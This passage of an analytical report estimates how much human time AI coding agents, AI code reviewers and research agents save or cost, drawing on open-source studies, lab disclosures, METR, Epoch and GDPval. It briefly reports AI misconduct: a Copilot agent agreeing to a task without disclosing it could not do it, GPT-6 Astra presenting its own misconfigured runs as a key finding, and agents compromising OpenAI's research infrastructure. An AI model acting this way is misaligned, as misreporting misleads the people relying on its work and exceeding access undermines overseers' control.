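| Claude Code | 59.0% | 2 hours | 2.9% |
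| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 1.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 0.1% |

These differences don't show that Codex wrote the best code, because people use the agents differently and in different projects. Russo found that about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to close was between repositories, even after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and several features of the repository.

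In early 2026, agents' pull requests still merged about three times as fast as human-written ones, although people reviewed similar shares of both. Instant merges therefore can't be the whole explanation for the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, because in the same repositories agents' pull requests changed about as many files and somewhat more lines.

A more likely reason is that project owners and members, who often have permission to merge their own work, start a larger share of the agents' pull requests. In the Russo sample, they launched 43.8% of agents' pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. Agents can also answer a comment within minutes, while a volunteer may take days, so a longer discussion can still finish sooner.

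Some discussions achieve little. Zhong and colleagues found that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change without any exchange with an AI agent, compared with 17.5% of those about agents' code. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked Copilot to move some of its changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but didn't say it couldn't create one until the reviewer asked where it was.

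Dao and colleagues also looked for "ghosting", in which a person gives feedback, no new code follows for more than 14 days, and the project rejects the change. They describe this as a hidden tax on maintainers' attention, but under their strict definition it affected only 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests they checked, or about 90. The definition excludes stalled pull requests that nobody has closed, so the true number is higher.

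### The cost to volunteer maintainers

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, complain most about strangers who submit AI-written code they haven't checked. AIDev contains few such submissions. People with no formal link to the project started only 3.7% of the agents' pull requests in the Russo sample, though for a fifth of the pull requests the records didn't include who had started the agent. AIDev also misses AI-written code that people submit under their own names with no trace of the tool.

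When an outside contributor uses an agent, the contributor saves time, but a maintainer has to check the result. Suppose a contributor spends five minutes on each of ten AI-written pull requests, a maintainer spends 20 minutes reviewing each, and only one is good enough to merge. Writing that change by hand would have taken the contributor two hours, and reviewing it would have taken the maintainer 20 minutes. The agent saves the contributor 70 minutes but raises the total time for both people from 140 minutes to 250.

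Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% of respondents said they needed more evidence before approving it. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They were also more likely to rewrite part of an AI-written change to check its logic, which takes time. If ownership was unclear, 29.3% would pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. This caution is compatible with the instant merges in AIDev if many of those came from maintainers using their own agents.

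*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises several studies of how AI-generated contributions affect projects. In one, Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would have been without the AI influx. The lower rate could reflect worse submissions or maintainers becoming quicker to reject people they don't know.

If maintainers have become stricter, this also hurts some newcomers who did careful work. An older study by Pinto and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away may lose future maintainers, though little code.

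Hora and Robbes, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. If contributors follow such rules, some of the checking moves from maintainers back to them.

There is little evidence on whether the rules work. Chen and colleagues (a different group from those already mentioned) found that projects with AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in reviews, and that their code quality also differed. Fuller discussion could mean that contributors explain their work better, or that maintainers spend more time on it. Russo could not test whether policies explained the differences between repositories, because only 7 of 316 had one in force when an agent's pull request arrived.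 Far more of the repositories (53.5%) had a file of instructions for agents.

Projects can also decide which pull requests are worth a person's time, and some seem to do this already. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests will take the most work, using only what is known when the agent opens them, such as the number of lines and the types of file. They defined these as the fifth with the most reviews and comments. Flagging the 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest caught 69% of that fifth, whereas a random choice would catch 20%. The model was less accurate on repositories that were not in its training data. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines,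 quickly rejecting complex changes that come without a plan, and setting a 14-day time limit.

This could help maintainers plan their time, but the model learned which changes people had discussed, and those may not be the ones that most needed checking. A small change with a serious fault would count as needing little review effort if someone had merged it in a minute.

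## Whether AI reviewers relieve human reviewers

A project can have an AI reviewer read every pull request instead of choosing which ones a person should read. It starts when someone opens a pull request or asks for a review. It reads the changed lines, and some tools also search the rest of the repository and run other checking programs. The AI reviewer then comments on particular lines, and the author can fix the code, reply to the comments or ignore them. A colleague may then review the change in full, approve it because the AI found nothing serious, or never open it.

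In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 68% of respondents said AI had influenced how they review code. Of those, 86% (about 58% of all respondents) used it to find problems before a person reviewed the code.

### What a comment saves and costs

An AI reviewer saves human time when it catches a fault that a colleague would otherwise have had to find, describe and check again after the fix. It costs time when someone has to read a comment and work out that it is wrong. If people spend an average of c minutes dealing with each comment, a share v of comments is useful, and each useful one saves s minutes, the reviewer saves time when

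v × s > c.

If each comment takes 2 minutes to deal with and a useful one saves 8, at least a quarter of the comments have to be useful to make up for the time spent on them. This leaves out the time saved by catching faults that no person would have caught, which might be much greater.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, estimated the share of useful comments from CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 open-source repositories up to September 2025. Of the 31,073 comments that developers replied to, they accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. At that acceptance rate, a useful comment has to save about 2.7 times as many minutes as an average comment takes to deal with, just to break even. Developers rejected comments because they were wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change, or because they didn't fit the project's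 way of working.

But developers had replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects. Someone who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while someone who disagrees may want to explain why, so the true acceptance rate could be higher. It could also be lower if developers ignored most of the comments they didn't reply to.

Even correct comments take time to check. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised, but checking its comments took up any time they saved. They also concentrated on the code it had flagged, so they might have missed faults elsewhere.

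*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. This increase doesn't show that reviewers worked longer, because it measures elapsed time and the trend varied between projects. Both studies also used models that are now old.

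### A survey of 2,590 developers at one company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Kaia Newman, then a Microsoft intern, and three Microsoft researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads, but sent the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. (A different Newman analysed METR's first trial.)

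In a survey, 62% of the 911 people who answered agreed that it had been difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of review over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. In answer to a separate question, 56% said keeping up was harder than before authors used AI to write code, and 22% said it was easier.

The researchers then compared this difficulty with four measures of AI review: whether people had used it, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up (r = 0.16, p = 0.006), but this correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Those who saw AI comments more often also reported slightly more difficulty, but this correlation was weaker (ρ = 0.08) and not statistically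 significant.

Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster at reviewing. Smaller shares said it had made their reviews worse (4%) or slowed them down (11%).

Both results can be right if the number of pull requests grew more than review speed did. Someone who reviews 20 pull requests a week at 20 minutes each spends 6 hours 40 minutes reviewing. If AI cuts each review to 15 minutes but the number of pull requests grows to 30, the total rises to 7 hours 30 minutes. People may also have overestimated how much faster AI made them, as developers did in METR's first trial.

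The survey can't settle this, because different people answered the questions about review difficulties and the questions about using AI. The researchers randomly gave most respondents one set or the other to keep the survey short. The two groups should be similar on average, but nobody can check whether the people who said AI made them faster also found it easier to keep up.

The correlation doesn't show causation either. People with the most to review have the most reason to try AI, and one interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. AI could ease such people's load and still leave them reporting more difficulty than non-users. The comparison also misses benefits that users and non-users share. When authors run an AI reviewer before asking for a human review, all their colleagues have fewer faults to point out. Only 18% of respondents were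 non-users, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

Respondents' complaints suggest that problems with AI review use up some of the time it saves. 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex at least half the time. 28% said AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

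### The practices developers rated most helpful

Respondents most favoured having authors run AI review on their own changes before asking a person to look. Of the respondents, 69% had used this practice or seen it used. In the researchers' ranking model, this had a 29% chance of being the top choice, compared with 20% for running several passes or agents on one change, the second-ranked option.

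The survey also covered practices that don't depend on AI. Respondents chose their top two from those they had used or seen.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and why | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
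| Hold training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favours common practices. Only 12% had seen training sessions, but roughly four in five of those people put them in their top two. Among people who had seen self-review, about two in three put it in their top two.

The most popular practices move work from the reviewer to the author. If an author spends ten minutes correcting faults that a reviewer would have needed ten minutes to point out, the team saves no time overall, but its scarce reviewers gain ten minutes. The author may also need less time because they know the change better. The evidence for these practices is opinion about what helped, and the researchers did not measure whether any of them saved time.

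### Faster decisions in open-source projects

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026. Each project started with no generative AI reviewers, then used language models that comment on a change, and later used agents that can also look up context and run tools. The study measured the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.

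| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Before AI reviewers | With agent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually (46% of projects) | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Quickly, once agents arrived (32%) | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Quickly, starting with the earlier language models (22%) | 5.4 days | 5.3 days, not significant |

Dividing review time by the number of lines can make reviews look faster when changes have only become longer. If a review takes a day, it scores 5 days per thousand lines for a 200-line change but 2.5 for a 400-line change. In the first two groups of projects, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But some of the improvement is probably real, because reviews that an agent started, or in which several agents took part, were also 16 to 48% less likely to last more than two days.

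The quality of reviews did not clearly improve. Zhong's team counted warning signs such as very large changes, missing context and repeated use of the same reviewer. Most kinds of review involving AI had more of these signs than human-only reviews. But the increase came mainly from repeated use of the same reviewer, which the study defines as one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that reads every pull request always meets that definition. The study therefore gives little evidence that reviews got worse, and it doesn't measure how many faults they missed.

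When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agent usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The agent may have saved that person a long inspection, or the person may have skipped one that the change needed. The earlier language models seem to have added work when they joined a discussion that a person had started. People wrote a median of four comments in those reviews, compared with two in human-only reviews.

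Faster decisions can also attract more work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used staggered difference-in-differences to compare 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. Adopters went on to handle about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total. Some of those comments may be the AI's own.

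Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level. Those from bots, most of which were simple programs that follow fixed rules rather than AI agents, kept rising. At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot's was about 21% less likely.

This is closer to causal evidence than the survey, but Xu and colleagues counted maintainers as adopters from the first time Copilot reviewed a pull request they handled. That is more likely to happen in a busy month, so a rising workload may have led to adoption rather than resulted from it. They excluded that first pull request, but the rest of a busy period would still be in the data.

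### Letting software approve changes

An AI reviewer saves the most human time when no person has to check the change afterwards. Meta skips human review for changes that company rules and a risk score classify as safe enough. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the company's RADAR system has reviewed and merged hundreds of thousands of changes, and that developers reverted them a third as often as other changes.

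Low-risk changes should be reverted less often whoever reviews them, so the revert rate alone doesn't show that the AI reviews as well as people do. Better evidence is that Meta extended automatic approval from roughly the safest quarter of changes to the safest half and reports no loss of safety.

Riskier changes are a harder test for AI reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5 at high effort, took under a minute and cost about 12 cents per review. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones.

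Suppose 17 of every 100 changes are wrong, about the share Shen and colleagues found among Django patches that pass the usual tests. Opus would reject about 14 changes, nine wrong and five correct. A person who read only those 14 would avoid reading the other 86 but miss about eight wrong changes. Some of the eight might be acceptable, because the stricter tests often check behaviour that the original bug report may not require.

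Running the same AI reviewer again may not help much. When Shen's team had Opus repeat 20 reviews, it never changed a verdict. Developers who rated several passes as helpful may have given each pass different instructions.

An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on another LeadDev survey, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and so has a commercial interest in the second figure, but studies of company records also found that review had become a bottleneck.

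In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually checked what an AI reviewer flagged. If a team both reviews the code manually and checks the AI's comments, the AI reviewer saves time only if its corrections shorten the manual review by more than the comments take to check. Dropping the manual review saves the time spent on it, but the team then depends on the AI to catch the faults.

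How much a team loses by replacing human review with AI review depends on how carefully people were reading before. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, AI review spread as human review declined, and the revert rate did not rise. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays anecdotes of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. Automating these approvals would remove the record of human review but very little actual scrutiny. Automating a careful review would lose more, including what the reviewer learns. One interviewee in *Level Up!* did not want a review agent to run unattended because reviewing was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

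CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and requires human review for engineers who release risky changes without asking for it. Few organisations could copy this now, since only 22% of respondents said theirs tracked defects that reach users.

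## Human steering of research agents at AI laboratories

AI laboratories probably delegate more of their work to agents than any other employers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures in 2026 on how much of that work still involves a person.

OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, reports that in mid-August agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. A November post with the same main title put the average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

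Given these numbers, a researcher who spent eight hours only supervising agents could have given each hour of agent running time at most about 19 minutes in August and 11 minutes by October. The real figures must be lower, because researchers also do other work. But each researcher's total supervision time may not have fallen, since there were more agent hours to supervise.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone

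OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post, estimates how often agents completed delegated tasks without a person stepping in.

| Estimated time for a person to do the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI explained how it had made similar estimates. An AI agent classified tasks from researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Those may take the most human judgement to check, in which case the success rates are too high for delegated work as a whole.

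The estimated success rates vary widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. One likely reason is that monitoring mostly involves reading measurements and reporting when something looks wrong, while serving code has to give correct answers, run fast and handle heavy traffic, and improving one of these can worsen another.

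This spread makes the trend harder to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. If 40% of tasks were monitoring and 60% were serving code, agents would complete 47% of them alone at OpenAI's rates. If the shares were reversed, they would complete 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI saw a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from researchers choosing tasks better suited to agents.

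Either way, under the break-even rule from the first section, using an agent on a three-hour task saved time in March only if directing it and checking its work took less than 41 minutes. In October, the limit was 83 minutes. With a success rate of 25%, the limit is 45 minutes, and with 79% it is 142 minutes. These limits are too strict because they assume that a person redoes every task the agent did not finish alone.

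### What the other tasks needed

In the six months covered by OpenAI's September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a single sentence or an hour of debugging, so this share doesn't show how much time people spent. Some of the tasks might have succeeded without intervention.

An invented example shows why the split between helped and failed tasks matters. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 six-hour tasks and spends 40 minutes directing and checking each one. The agent finishes 35 alone, another 35 need 30 minutes of help, and the researcher redoes the last 30 by hand. The average human time is

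40 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.30 × 360 = 158.5 minutes,

less than half of the original six hours. The failed tasks account for 108 of those minutes and the interventions for about 10. Even if each intervention took two hours, the average would be only 190 minutes. In this example, reducing outright failures would save far more time than reducing interruptions.

Agents also seem to have spared some colleagues work at OpenAI. Several teams there held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in a main technical support channel fell too, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Better infrastructure could explain part of these declines. In code review, by contrast, agents often add to colleagues' work.

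Agents can also create work for people that a task's success rate doesn't measure. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with new restrictions, and teams had to reorganise their work to fit the more secure environment.

People still choose most of the research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. In interviews for the November post, researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's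 view that "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If that trade would leave a team's output unchanged, agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers gave METR, but both figures depend on how well people can imagine working without AI.

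OpenAI has an interest in high success rates. It sells Codex, and it publicly set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026, which it says it has met, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was warning about the dangers of rapid progress and hoping for an industry slowdown. Evidence of fast automation also supports that argument.

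### Code changes that people steered at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's finding that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person can steer a change without writing any of it, for example by telling the agent that it has misunderstood a request.

Within the 88%, therefore, a change that needed one short correction counts the same as one that a person spent a day rewriting. The other 12% may also have taken human time, since a person may have read and approved a change without steering it. Small automatic updates could also make up much of the 12%, because a one-line edit counts as much as a new system.

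Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The 88% doesn't contradict Kavukcuoglu, because people can steer nearly every change and still work much faster with that help. The lack of a significant speed-up is harder to reconcile with the interview, unless the gains came very recently.

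Crediting AI with faster releases helps Google sell Gemini, but reporting little acceleration may also serve its interests by reassuring governments worried about self-improving AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic, where METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, model performance, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

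METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

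Human time per unit of progress depends on the number of researchers as well as the pace of progress. If the pace doubled while the number of researchers grew by half, human time per unit of progress would fall by only a quarter. If the number of researchers also doubled, it would not fall at all.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If researchers were about to run out of time to direct agents or check their work, that should have counted as one. But the finding does not rule out a bottleneck that slows progress without stopping it. Anthropic had said earlier that code review had become a bottleneck, before it introduced an AI reviewer.

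Research may also depend less on review than ordinary software development does. A researcher can often test a change to a training method by training a small model and comparing its score, without reading every line of code. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where such checks work best.

Outsiders can't examine most of the basis for these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

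The staff surveys deserve particular caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's survey of how staff used models provided little evidence about risk. METR considered the sample too small and the questions not detailed enough, and it had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, but is partly based on Claude's own ratings.

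If 26% of the work needed no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. Time spent supervising the AI would reduce that gain, and AI help with the other 74% would increase it.

Anthropic also has conflicting incentives when it reports how much AI speeds up its work. *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figures came out days after Anthropic filed to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, when evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the earlier pace, which gives the company a reason to keep its estimate of the acceleration below that level.

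In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

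### Why these measures don't give minutes

| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of two to four hours finished without intervention | 46% | Time spent writing requests and checking results |
| Google DeepMind: code changes a person steered or contributed to | About 88% | How long each person's part took |
| Anthropic: work led by Claude, weighted by human working time | 26% | Time spent supervising that work |
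| METR: Anthropic's pace of model improvement | About twice the earlier pace | How many hours people worked |

Google DeepMind counted code changes of any size, while OpenAI counted tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. Subtracting Google DeepMind's 88% from 100% therefore does not show that its agents are less independent than OpenAI's.

Both measures can also improve while supervision takes more time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks and corrects it once on each, taking three minutes each time. A newer agent completes nine without correction, but the researcher spends two hours debugging the tenth. The share completed alone rises from zero to 90% and the share steered falls from 100% to 10%, yet the time spent on corrections rises from 30 minutes to two hours. METR did count active hours in its pilot with the fine-tuning script, but only for two models on one task.

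### What people at Epoch would have had to repair

Epoch AI tested agents on work its own staff do, which gives a better idea of what a person has to notice. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee.

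In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, and someone would still have to find and fix each mistake.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Raising the limit takes seconds, but a person would first have to suspect the finding and look at the failed runs, and afterwards repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

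Mistakes like this take longer to repair once other work depends on them. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it.

Some faults were matters of judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

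Newer models' work still needed checking. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A higher score reduces repair time but not necessarily checking time. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, each of which takes three minutes to check and 15 minutes to repair if the model failed it. If the model meets 65% of the requirements, a person needs 60 minutes for checking and 105 minutes for repairs. At 82%, repairs take 54 minutes, but checking still takes 60 because the person doesn't know in advance which requirements the model missed. The total time falls by less than a third, even though the number of faults falls by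 almost half.

Having the same models check the work would be risky, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Epoch doesn't sell these models, but its staff were judging how well AI could do their own jobs. They did remove one basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

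## Checking AI output in office and clinical work

Epoch AI's tests showed how much repair AI-made work would need from a person, but not how long checking it takes. OpenAI's *GDPval* estimated checking time for a much wider range of jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Other experts in each occupation then compared unlabelled results from an AI model and a human professional.

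### Review time in GDPval

Professionals estimated that the 220 tasks OpenAI made public took an average of 404 minutes each to do by hand. GPT-5 produced a result in about four and a half minutes. Reviewing a result took 109 minutes, according to the graders' software.

GPT-5 looks 90 times as fast as a human if the human's time is simply divided by the model's. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures exclude the human input that real work needs. The table shows how much of the gain remains if an expert reviews each result, then does the task by hand unless the model's version is better than a professional's.

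| Model | Rated better than the professional's work | Speed-up ignoring review | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

With one attempt by GPT-5, the average task takes 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404). This includes 4.5 minutes for the model to run, 109 minutes for review, and the time a person spends doing the task when the model's attempt fails. The total is 44 minutes, or 11%, less than the 404 minutes the task takes without the model. The calculation that ignores review gives a saving of 99%. Counting both review and running time, an attempt is worth making only if the model wins at least 28% of comparisons (113.5/404). o4-mini is just above that threshold, but GPT-4o is far below it,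 so each further attempt with GPT-4o wastes more time.

The 109 minutes may be too high an estimate for someone checking work they requested. The graders had to read the request and any reference files, then compare at least two results. If checking took half as long, GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt would be 1.32. But the graders only had to choose the better result, and someone responsible for the work might check it more carefully.

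The standard for accepting a result makes a bigger difference. OpenAI had other experts rate the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated 29% of these results bad or catastrophic, and most often chose "acceptable but subpar". If people redid only the bad and catastrophic results, they would redo about 18% of tasks instead of 61%, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. However, they would be accepting some work of lower quality than a professional's.

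About 3% of the losing results, or up to one in 55 of all tasks, were catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches all of these mistakes and, as *GDPval* warns, leaves out their cost.

The 44 minutes saved at the strict standard don't account for the time spent writing the request. A person who took more than 44 minutes to explain the task and gather the files would have finished sooner by hand. A shorter request takes less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length.

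The formula also makes AI look worse than it should by leaving out the time someone would often spend reviewing a professional's work. The average of 404 minutes may also be too low, since a table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks. With that figure, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.24.

### Newer models with the same review time

Newer models have scored higher than those in the original paper. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. By April 2026, the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's launch results. Both scores count ties as successes, so they aren't comparable with the 39% for GPT-5. The comparable score for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, was 47.6%.

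Here is the expected human time if people accept wins and ties, redo everything else by hand, and still take 109 minutes to review each result. It excludes the model's running time.

| Model | Wins or ties | Human time per task | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 321 minutes | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 227 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 minutes | 2.4 |
| A model that never lost | 100% | 109 minutes | 3.7 |

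With Claude Opus 4.1, people would spend most of their time redoing failed tasks. With GPT-5.5, they would spend almost two thirds of their time on review, so a better model could save at most another 61 minutes unless review also got faster. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it said the model worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, a figure that compares only the time taken to produce the work.

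Review may have become quicker or slower since 2025. Output with fewer mistakes is easier to check, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

High-scoring work may also need changes before an employer can use it, as Epoch's tests showed. GDPval's graders chose the better of two results, and a result can be better than a professional's and still contain a mistake that someone has to fix. GDPval's tasks also came with full instructions.

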